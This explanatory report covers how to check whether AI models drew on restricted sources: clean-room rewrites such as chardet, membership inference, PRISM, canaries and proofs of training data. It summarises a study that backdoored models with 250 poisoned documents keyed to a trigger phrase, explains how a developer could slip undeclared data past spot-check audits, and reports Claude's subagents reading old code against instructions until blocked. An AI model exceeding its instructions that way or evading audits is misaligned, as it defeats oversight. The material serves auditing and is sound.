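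Blanchard's main evidence is the finished code. JPlag, a plagiarism detector, compares programs while ignoring names and formatting. It found an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. The three matching passages were import statements, standard command-line code and a false positive on a list of language codes. Most earlier pairs of consecutive versions had scored above 80%. The design also changed, from dozens of detectors running in parallel, each with its own running score, to 12 stages that process the text in sequence.

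The low JPlag score is good evidence that little of the old wording survives. It is less clear what the score shows about whether Claude drew on the old code, because nobody has measured how often JPlag gives such a low score to a rewrite made with the original in view. Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation into the programming language Lisp would also score low, though most people would call it derived from the original.

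Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of independently written libraries score this low. If only 5% of rewrites made from the original do, the low score reduces a 50% suspicion of copying to 5%. If 70% do, which seems possible for a model told to choose a new design, the suspicion falls only to about 42%. Someone could estimate the real figure by giving Claude the old source, asking it to rewrite the library with a different architecture, and running JPlag on the result.

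Blanchard also compared chardet with encoding detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox. All of them rule out impossible encodings and rank the rest by statistical frequency. NEC made the same argument, and it explains the shared outline fairly well. However, IBM's detector is an imperfect control because it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet.

Blanchard is probably right about copyright. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new release to keep the old license, since nobody had identified protected material that survived in it. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker thinks this analysis is probably correct. But version 7 is not independent of version 6 in the wider sense, because Blanchard deliberately had Claude reuse tables of encodings that he had compiled for the old library.

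### Claw-code and ArtCraft

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, a program that lets developers use Claude from the command line. Within hours, Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's Codex to port Claude Code's core features to Python. In *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, written as instructkr (2026), Jin called the port a "clean-room Python rewrite" but described a session that went from reading the original's structure to producing working Python, and a command for checking the port against a local copy of the leak. Gregg and Koustenis likewise report that the leaked code went directly into the AI system. This was not a clean room, because nothing separated the implementer from the original.

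A better clean room was possible. Claude Code's source had been private, so Codex had probably not trained on much of it, although Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) notes that outsiders had already reverse-engineered the program. One person could have written a specification, and another could have given it to Codex on a machine without the leaked files. That would have answered most of the copyright objection, but not a claim that the specification contained trade secrets.

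Anthropic's takedown notices initially removed more than 8,000 repositories, and heise's *Claude Code Leak* (2026) reports that the company soon narrowed them to just under a hundred. Claw-code stayed online, but this is little evidence that it was independent, because no court examined it and Anthropic may have had other reasons to hold back. For example, its lead engineer had said that AI wrote all his recent contributions to Claude Code, which could make it hard to establish the human authorship that American copyright requires.

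ArtCraft is a more plausible candidate. In October 2026 its chief executive, Brandon Thomas, announced "clean-room replacements", built with Claude Opus 5.5, for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop. Guadamuz (2026) reports in *Recreating Adobe* that ArtCraft claims to rely on public specifications and on observing how Adobe's software behaves. The Photoshop substitute, for example, uses Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format.

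Adobe keeps its current source code private, so Claude is unlikely to have trained on it. The Computer History Museum published the source code of the 1990 version of Photoshop in 2013, but that code is too old to explain much of a modern program. What happened during the project is less certain. Guadamuz notes that outsiders do not know how much of the code Claude wrote, or whether the clean-room claim would hold up under scrutiny.

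The project's own roadmap rates the programs 45% ready for real work, according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones Says They Are “Not Anywhere Close”* (2026). That doesn't show whether anything was copied either, because an unfinished imitation can still contain copied parts.

Developers can also blur the separation without seeing source code. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* (2026) describes a tool called REA that lets an AI agent inspect a finished program, work out how a feature operates and build a version of it. Inspecting the compiled program is the specification team's job, so if the same agent then writes the replacement, there is no clean room.

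### What the Ninth Circuit decided

No court has yet ruled on whether a model's rewrite can count as a clean room. A September 2026 decision about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code, did not decide that question. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the names, notices and license terms attached to it. They relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing or altering such information.

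In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, Judge Miller (2026) wrote that the programmers had standing to sue but had not stated a claim under that section. By their own account, Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work. The court declined to consider a separate theory about the models' inputs because the programmers had forfeited it.

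The phrase "new works" does not mean that Copilot created the code independently. The complaint included examples of nearly verbatim reproduction, and the court was not considering an ordinary infringement claim. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the court's refusal to expand a narrow provision into a new source of liability, which fairly describes the ruling's scope.

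### What a clean room for a model would need

The most important requirement is a model whose training excluded the original, along with forks, translations and documents that quote its code. Dates can sometimes establish this with little work. If the public could download the model's weights before the original first leaked or appeared online, the model cannot have been trained on the original unless a copy had already leaked privately. For a library that has been public since 2006, the developer would probably have to train a capable coding model without it and then prove what went into the training run.

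The specification needs a reviewer who knows the original and checks for revealing names as well as copied code. Test files need the same review. Ronacher, a Python developer who says he is biased because he wanted chardet relicensed, describes the rewrite as pointing Claude only to the interface and the test suite. But a test suite can also contain its authors' choices, and an implementer can pick them up from the expected answers.

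Technical barriers have to replace instructions. Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code, and its subagents read it anyway. He stopped them by refusing permission and moving the new project away from the old folder. A stricter setup would run the model on a machine with no copy of the original and no internet connection. People who know the original would be allowed to report that a test had failed, but not to suggest a fix.

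The logs should cover every prompt, file, search and subagent, including those from abandoned attempts. Otherwise a developer could run the rewrite twenty times, let the model see the original in some of those runs, and publish only the transcript that looks cleanest.

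## Can tests on a finished model show that a source was absent?

People who want to check a developer's denial often have only the finished model and a copy of the restricted source. They can run statistical tests for traces of the source in the model's behavior. A negative result is almost no evidence of absence if the source is a single document that would have appeared in training only once, because the tests so often miss such documents. For a collection of a few dozen documents or more, a negative result can be strong evidence, but only if someone has shown that the same test detects training on such a collection in a model that did train on one.

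### How the tests work

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To test a text, an evaluator runs it through the model and records the probability assigned to each token in the text. The model's *loss* on the text is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was part of it. *Membership inference* tests use such signals to guess whether a text was in the training data.

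Some texts have a low loss even in models that did not train on them, because they are simple or follow a common template. Better tests compare the model being tested, the *target*, with a *reference model* that is similar but did not train on the text. If the target's average log-probability per token is −2.10 and the reference's is −2.15, the score is the difference, 0.05, and the tester flags the text if the score exceeds some threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but less power. To compare tests without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *AUC*, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect test.

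Only some commercial services provide token probabilities. For the others, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's written output. The tester prompts the model with the opening of a text, samples several continuations and measures how much they overlap with the original continuation.

### How well they work on a single document

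Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to find out how well the best membership inference tests could perform. They compared each target model with 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a common pool of texts. When the targets had made one pass over a dataset of the usual size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest target, which had about a billion parameters. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC to 0.797 for one small model. For many individual texts, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training data, could reverse the test's result.

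An October 2026 experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), comes closer to the ideal comparison with a control model. They used OLMo 2 1B, for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and its order. They re-ran the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining and swapped in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The control was the institute's own model, which had processed the same data in the same order except for the swaps.

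For 4,832 of these pairs, neither document had been in the earlier training data and the inserted one went in once. That single exposure made its tokens about 2% more probable on average, relative to its partner's. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the exposure did leave a trace. But token probabilities also vary a lot between documents for other reasons, and at a 1% false positive rate the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined version detected 8.8%. Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that matches training and non-training texts on quality, date and vocabulary, gives comparable results, with average AUCs of 0.66 and 0.56 for two popular scores.

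Some documents are easier to detect. The detection rate reached 52% for short StackExchange posts once Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for that site. Repetition also raised the rate for arXiv papers, from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, though each of the higher counts had only about 100 pairs.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) seems to contradict this last result. Nik Khah looked up exactly how often sentences from six novels occur in the public training data of two model families. The loss barely separated these sentences from comparison sentences (AUC 0.60), and those with hundreds of copies were no easier to detect than those with fewer than ten. Famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, reached an AUC of 0.83. The results probably differ because Nik Khah scored sentences of 10 to 16 words without a close reference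 model, whereas Banaei and colleagues scored whole papers against a near-twin model. The number of copies a test needs depends heavily on what comparison is available to the tester.

### Pooling weak signals

*Dataset inference* tests whether a developer trained on a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. The tester scores every document and compares the average score with that of similar documents the developer could not have used. Averaging helps because training adds a small gain to every document's score, while the noise in the scores partly cancels out.

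For OLMo, the average difference within a pair was 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, so the noise in a single pair is larger than the expected difference. Averaging only 13 pairs reduces the noise to 0.0309/√13, or about 0.0086, so the expected difference is about 2.6 times the noise. A test with a 5% false positive rate reports use when the difference exceeds about 1.6 times the noise, which gives it a power of about 80%.

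This calculation assumes a reference that is nearly identical to the target. A reference retrained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, requiring 14 pairs. The public checkpoint from before the final training stage required 87.

### Why a positive result may not prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference tests cannot support an accusation that a commercial model was trained on a particular text. The accuser has to show that the test has a low false positive rate. The direct way to measure that rate is to train many models without the text and run the test on them. An outsider can't do this because the rest of the training data and the training method are secret, and retraining would cost too much.

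Accusers therefore use other texts in place of other models, and Zhang and colleagues identify problems with each version of this test. Articles published after the developer stopped collecting data are certainly not in the training data, but they mention newer events and may differ in style. Choosing a newspaper's articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces that difference. But if the developer last collected that newspaper's articles a year before the cutoff, none of the tested articles were in the training data, even if older ones were.

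An author might instead test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published text than to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with an imaginary case in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the books from its data. The model will still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" in the text of the novel, because it trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles that use the published name. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer used the book.

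Later measurements show that these errors can be large. Banaei and colleagues took sets of 13 arXiv papers that neither of their models had trained on and compared them with StackExchange posts. The test wrongly reported use in more than 99.9% of trials, because the other arXiv papers they had inserted into the training data made all arXiv text more probable. Nik Khah made comparison sentences by changing one word in a novelist's originals. The model gave the original a higher probability in over 90% of pairs, and the margin was about the same whether the training data contained one copy of the original or a hundred. The difference seems to come from the novelist's better choice of word, not from memory.

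The argument is convincing for an outsider testing a closed model. It is weaker when the tester has the developer's data and computers, as a court-appointed expert might, because that person could train at least some of the missing models.

### What a negative result needs

To clear a developer, a tester has to know the test's power, which is how often it flags models that did train on the source. Measuring this requires such models, and they are much easier to make than models that never saw the source. Anyone with a clean model can continue training it on the source, whereas removing a source means retraining from a point before it was added. A comparable model deliberately trained on the source is called a *positive control*. If the test flags the control but not the target, that is evidence for the developer, but if it flags neither, the result is uninformative.

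Dataset inference has failed to detect data that a model was trained on. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) tried it on five of the datasets they had used to train a model. At the usual 5% threshold, it detected two. For the other three, a report of "no evidence of use" would have been accurate even though the model had been trained on them.

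The control also has to resemble the suspected use in timing and format. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted in the first sixth of their run had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end, while those inserted in the last sixth had lost at least 18%. The early documents were still about as detectable at the end because their initial effect was larger, but that depends on how the developer schedules training. Later training to follow instructions left 89% of the average effect but cut the AUC from 0.767 to 0.697. When the model had trained on the LaTeX source of a paper, the effect measured on text extracted from the PDF was only about 35% as large.

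In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released pairs of models that could serve as controls. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on the same text plus passages, biographies and test questions that the researchers had randomly assigned to appear up to 256 times. They found that a password that appears once is memorized less well when the corpus is larger, so a control trained on a small corpus would overstate how well a test works on a commercial model.

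The control should start from a model known not to have trained on the source, rather than from the target. If the developer had already used the source secretly, a control made from the target would have trained on it twice, and Banaei and colleagues found that a repeat exposure is much easier to detect than a first one (an AUC of about 0.96).

The table applies these measurements to a developer who is 50% likely to have used the source. The power values for one document and for 13 pairs were measured. The other power values are calculated from the measured effects, assuming that the averages follow a normal distribution and that changing the format doesn't change the noise. The false positive rate is 1% for the single document and 5% elsewhere.

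| Test | Power | Probability of use after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| One document, near-identical reference | 3.8% | 49% |
| 13 matched pairs, near-identical reference | 80% | 17% |
| 30 matched pairs, near-identical reference | about 99% | about 1% |
| 30 matched pairs, earlier public checkpoint as reference | about 43% | about 37% |
| 30 matched pairs, near-identical reference, but the developer trained on another format | about 39% | about 39% |

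With 30 documents and a good reference, a negative result is nearly conclusive evidence that the developer did not train on those texts in that form. It is only weak evidence that the developer did not train on a converted copy, and a paraphrase would presumably be even harder to detect. The figures also come from one small model, and the inserted documents always began at the start of a training window, which may have made them easier to detect.

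Mario Rodríguez Mestre's drafts on the enzymes could be a suitable collection for such a test. He would need comparable writing that he had never typed into Claude, and Anthropic would have to supply a reference model and the token probabilities.

### PRISM, a test for non-use

Shetty and colleagues designed their own test, PRISM, to establish directly that a developer did not use a dataset. It works because documents that are hard for one language model to predict tend to be hard for others too. Training a model on the documents makes the hard ones easier for it, which changes how it ranks them by difficulty. For two open models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the rankings of a set of arXiv documents had a correlation of 0.82. After the researchers trained the smaller model on those documents, along with other datasets and six billion tokens of other text,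 the correlation fell to 0.45.

A correlation is hard to interpret by itself, because models also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the dataset. PRISM therefore makes a comparison:

1. The tester picks a reference model that is known not to have trained on the dataset.
2. The tester trains a copy of the reference on the dataset and, at the same time, trains it to imitate the target's probabilities. The copy stands in for a version of the target that did use the dataset.
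3. Each of the three models scores every document. The score, Min-K%++, averages the log-probabilities of the least expected tokens, after adjusting each for the model's range of predictions at that point.
4. The tester calculates how well the target's ranking correlates with the reference's, and subtracts its correlation with the copy's. A positive difference suggests that the target did not use the dataset.
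5. The tester redraws the documents at random 10,000 times. If the difference is almost always positive (p < 0.05), PRISM reports non-use. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

On documents from PubMed, a medical database, the 410-million-parameter model not trained on them had a correlation of 0.84 with the reference and 0.42 with the copy. The model trained on them had correlations of 0.33 and 0.59. The tester needs the target's log-probabilities over its whole vocabulary but not its weights. Results were stable down to about 150 documents.

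The researchers used eight datasets of 359 to 990 documents, drawn from PubMed, arXiv, Hacker News, Common Crawl, Ubuntu chat logs, legal texts, Enron emails and Reddit. PRISM correctly reported non-use in all 32 pairings of a dataset with one of four Pythia models that had not trained on it. It never reported non-use for the one model that had trained on all eight datasets. When the researchers tested that model on held-out documents from the same eight sources, PRISM reported non-use for seven and was inconclusive for PubMed.

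Zero wrong clearances in eight cases is weak evidence that PRISM's clearances are reliable. If PRISM wrongly cleared 31% of models that had used a dataset, it would still get eight independent cases right about 5% of the time. At that rate, a clearance would lower a 50% suspicion only to about 24%. These cases are also not independent, since they all involve one small model. The researchers had already used that model to tune PRISM, on a Wikipedia dataset, and had found that some settings risked wrong clearances.

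The choice of reference matters even more. With two smaller Pythia models as references, PRISM wrongly cleared the trained model in six of eight cases. The p-value accounts for random variation in which documents were sampled, but not for the chance that a trained model still ranks them much as the reference does. A p-value below 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that only 5% of models that used the data would pass. Measuring the chance of such similar rankings would take many positive controls with different sizes and training histories.

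The reference model also must not have trained on the dataset. If it had, it might agree closely with a target that had also trained on it, and PRISM could wrongly clear the target. Shetty and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model older than the dataset, which works for this year's news but not for old public code such as chardet. For private material such as Mestre's drafts, an open model from another company would probably work. PRISM also assumes that the developer used all of the dataset or none of it, so it cannot rule out training on a tenth of it.

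### When a model can recite the text

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that continues a long, unusual passage word for word must have been trained on it, as most people would assume. They did this by removing such passages from the training data and training again from scratch. The original models had up to 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The researchers gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents.

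After the researchers deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and retrained, the new models still completed up to about 40% of them. Many of the completed sequences were templates, such as pages on family surnames that differ only in the name. The researchers found a near-duplicate in the training data for every other completed sequence they looked up. A stricter filter removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. It removed about 31% of the training data, but about 1% of the completions remained, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

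A completion therefore does not prove that the exact text was in the data. Developers often define a text as present if the data shares a run of *n* tokens with it (an *n-gram*), so a developer could truthfully report no match for a passage that the model recites. But the recited passages had mostly come from close variants, so a long and distinctive completion is good evidence that the training data contained something very similar to the source. Zhang and colleagues accept such completions as sound evidence of use when the prompt is short and many other continuations were plausible.

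A model's failure to recite a text is very weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. Even the easiest of these would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

### Canaries and watermarks

An owner who plans ahead can put a known limit on the false positive rate. Before publishing an article, the owner draws a canary at random from a list of, say, 1,000 strings and hides it in the page. Later, the owner ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss and reports that the model used the article if the canary is among the 10 with the lowest loss. If the model did not train on the article, its ranking is independent of the draw, so the chance that the canary is in the top 10 is 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, the false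 positive rate for the top *k* of *N* strings is at most *k*/*N* for any model.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the string must be drawn truly at random and must not influence anything else on the web, so a meaningless string in the page's hidden code works better than a memorable phrase. Mestre's nickname "jumbotrons" meets neither condition, because he chose it for its fit and his colleagues may have repeated it.

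A *watermark* spreads the random choice through the wording of the text. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then has a language model rewrite the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up some of the preference, and the owner can calculate how unlikely that would be by chance. According to Zhang and colleagues, detection works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. An owner's text could plausibly make up that share of a small fine-tuning set, but 5% of a trillion-token pretraining run is 50 billion tokens, far more than most owners could supply.

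The random draw fixes the false positive rate but not the power, so a failure to detect the canaries is no easier to interpret than any other negative result. Banaei and colleagues' results with synthetic texts, some of them random tokens, suggest that detection is difficult. Training raised the probability of these texts more than that of ordinary documents, but the scores varied so much between runs that the AUC was only 0.645. Hubble would allow a better measurement, because some of its inserted biographies contain random identifiers that appear a known number of times.

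Suppose a model trained once on an article ranks its canary in the top 10 5% of the time. A single canary outside the top 10 would then lower a 50% suspicion of use only to 49%. A publisher with 200 articles, each with its own canary, could report use if at least six canaries reached the top 10. This test would have a false positive rate of 1.6% and a power of 94%, so a negative result would lower a 50% suspicion to about 6%.

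Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that the developer's software strips hidden strings from every page before training. The test's power falls to about 48%, and the same negative result leaves a probability of about 35% that the developer used the articles. Planting more canaries would barely help, because the software would remove those too. If the developer trained only on paraphrases of the articles, the strings would certainly be gone, and the test would be equally likely to find nothing whether or not the developer had used the publisher's work.

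## Can a developer prove what went into a training run?

A developer can record its training run as it happens and let someone else check the record later. Published methods do this with modest overhead for models of up to about two billion parameters. Such a record can be strong evidence that the developer did not secretly train on a large collection, but it is weak evidence about a handful of documents unless someone re-runs nearly all of the training. No developer of a frontier model has published such a record.

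Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called this task *proof of training data*. The developer gives a checker the final weights, the dataset it claims to have used, the training settings and some record of the run. The checker should accept an honest account with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject one that reports a false dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δ's are small. The second requirement applies to any false account that is computationally feasible to construct. In the terms used for tests on finished models, δ₁ limits the false positive rate and 1 − δ₂ is the minimum power.

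The checker could repeat the whole run, but a government that checked every developer this way would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. Practical protocols are therefore designed to cost less.

### Fixing the inputs

The first step is a *commitment*, which stops the developer from later changing its account of the training data. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string. To commit to a dataset, the developer hashes every document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string is left, which it publishes before training starts. A billion documents take about 30 rounds, so the developer can later prove that a particular document was in the set by revealing about 30 hashes, without showing anyone the other documents.

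This fixes what the developer said it would train on, but it does not show that the developer used that data, or used only that data.

The developer also needs to commit to the starting weights, because weights of unknown origin might come from a model already trained on the restricted source. The checker needs the run to start from either random weights generated by a known procedure or an earlier model with its own training record.

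The last input is the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, including the order of the documents. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the hashes of all the documents, plus a small number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments. Changing one character in one document therefore changes the starting weights and the order of all the documents. This makes it very hard for a developer to train a model and then construct a more innocent dataset that would have produced the same weights.

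### Checkpoints and replay

Researchers introduced *proof-of-learning* in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. The developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals during training. The checker picks some intervals, retrains from the checkpoint at the start of each, and sees whether the result matches the checkpoint at the end. Later work showed that a dishonest developer could fool the early schemes.

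Choi and colleagues adapted the method to training data and added defenses against the attacks known at the time. They also added a test that takes little compute. It works because a model's memorization of a text is strongest just after training on that text. If the developer trained on the declared documents in the declared order, memorization of each group of documents should jump at the expected checkpoint. For the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, testing 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

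The memorization test can catch a developer that skipped some of the declared data, but not one that trained on something extra, because the checker does not know which extra texts to test. The checker can detect extra data by retraining the interval that contains it. In one experiment, retraining exposed an interval to which the researchers had added 5% of code from GitHub. But they concede that a modest addition in a few intervals would go undetected, and that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

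Proving what went into a training run is difficult partly because ordinary retraining never reproduces a checkpoint exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add in different orders, and the discrepancies grow during training. The checker therefore has to tolerate some distance between the retrained weights and the reported ones, and a small amount of undeclared data can change the weights by less than that distance.

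Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the tolerance in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, wrote a library that fixes the order of every sum and the other choices that vary between chips. A training step then gives the same result, to the last bit, on an Nvidia graphics processor, an ordinary processor or an Apple machine. They released a model with 1.6 billion parameters, its full dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and software that lets anyone re-run any step. An undeclared document would make the replay fail if it changed even one weight.

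One ordinary computer could not re-run all of OPEN-1B's training, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each certify some steps. If the volunteers picked steps at random, they would need about 4.6 checks per step on average to cover 99% of the run. With some coordination, one check per step would cover all of it.

Exact replay also works on larger models, at least for fine-tuning. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

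### What a spot check catches

Suppose that a checker replays each update with probability *p*, and that the developer made *k* updates using undeclared data. The probability that the checker replays at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A checker who replays a random 1% of a training run's updates has a 92% chance of replaying at least one undeclared update if there are 250 of them, but only about a 10% chance if there are 10.

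| Undeclared updates | Replaying 1% | Replaying 5% | Replaying 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 94% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If replay is exact, these percentages are the power of the audit. The false positive rate is close to zero, although chips occasionally make undetected arithmetic errors. If a checker thinks there is a 50% chance that the run included 250 undeclared updates, a clean audit of 1% of updates would lower that to about 7%. If the checker suspects only 10 undeclared updates, the same audit would lower the 50% to about 47%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 10, the checker would have to replay about 26% of the run.

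The figure of 250 comes from an experiment on deliberately harmful training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. 100 documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

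Souly and colleagues scattered their documents at random. If 250 documents fall into 250 different updates, a spot check of 1% of updates will probably include at least one. But each update processes a whole batch of documents. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, a batch held 491,520 tokens, enough for about 290 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. A developer could in principle put all 250 into one update, which a 1% check would miss 99% of the time. The documents might then have much less effect, since Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more of them when they were concentrated in fewer batches. They suspect that a model needs a number of successive training steps on such data to learn the behavior.

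Much smaller amounts of restricted data than these can matter, even a single private conversation. Mario Rodríguez Mestre's drafts on the enzymes might amount to ten documents, and a 1% audit that found none of them would be very weak evidence that a developer had not secretly trained on them.

An auditor can try to improve on random checks by replaying unusual updates more often. ReplayAudit finds these by ranking updates on two figures that the developer reports during training, the change in loss and the size of the change to the weights. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 updates for which Xia and colleagues had altered the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), but only 1 of 15 that they had skipped. On a smaller model, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two settings with altered learning rates. When skipped updates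 fell outside the unusual group, the audit took 38% longer than one with random checks. A batch with a few undeclared documents of ordinary prose would probably look like any other, so the ranking may not help much in detecting a restricted source.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A checker who replays an update must see the weights and the data, which many developers keep secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. The developer writes the computation as a huge set of equations and commits to the intermediate values. It then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if the equations did not hold.

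Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the available systems. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed, takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At this rate, proving 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days.

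A developer may be able to prove what data went into some fine-tuning runs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that ties a fine-tuned model to a committed dataset and fails if the developer swaps in a sample from outside it. A company could use this to show that it did not fine-tune on its customers' conversations. The proof would not cover the data used to train the original model.

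Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that proving the whole training of a large language model would take too much computation to be practical. In their method, the developer instead proves the finished model's loss on texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on a 512-token text took 131 seconds.

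This could make membership inference on closed models more trustworthy, because the owner of a source would no longer have to rely on the developer's reported loss for each document. It would not make the tests more powerful, and it does not show which data produced the weights.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that random sampling could make zero-knowledge proofs affordable even for the largest models. An earlier estimate that they cite put the cost of the usual approach at about 500,000 times that of the training. Their design works as follows:

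1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the developer's chips hash selected intermediate results. A device on the network, ideally one that the auditor owns, hashes the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor names a step. The developer re-runs it and proves that a random sample of the numbers in it are correct and match the hashes.

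If 1% of the numbers in a result were wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks would miss all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. This is the spot-check formula applied to the numbers within a step. A verifier still has to sample enough steps.

Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working proof of concept is about 36 months away. They list 13 open problems and consider the riskiest to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, at a useful scale. The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, both increasingly important in frontier AI.

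The design can support only coarse claims about what the data contains. A developer could use a random sample to prove that a public classifier flags no more than a stated share of the dataset. If the classifier flagged none of 10,000 sampled documents, the true share would probably be below 0.03%. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain nearly 300,000 that the classifier would flag.

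### Trusted hardware

A chip can provide the evidence instead. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the checker has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the protected part. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a few companies control the designs, which would be awkward for an agreement between rival countries. They expect custom chips for verification to take six to ten years.

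*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists other options, such as small chips that monitor memory traffic and tamper-proof enclosures around the processors. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that relies mainly on devices that tap network cables. Isolated computers would then examine random samples from records the developer had committed to in advance.

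All of these cover only the machines they are installed on, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* explicitly excludes undeclared computers from its scope. This is a serious gap for a restricted source, because a developer could train a model on the source elsewhere, then start the monitored run from that model's weights or train on text it generated.

### Training Witnesses

The most complete working system so far comes from Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*. It combines commitments, replay and a software substitute for trusted hardware. As the model trains, the system builds a certificate with a record for each update:

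1. Before the update, it records a short fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps) and hashes of the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records the new weights and the new optimizer state in the same way.
3. It derives a random number from everything recorded so far. The number decides whether to replay this update, usually with a probability of 1%.
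4. If so, it re-runs the declared update from the recorded inputs. It then compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one by a hash.

The updates that the system replays are drawn at random after the training record is made, so the developer cannot know in advance which ones to run honestly. The model's state at the end of each update must also match its state at the start of the next, so the developer cannot add extra training between updates.

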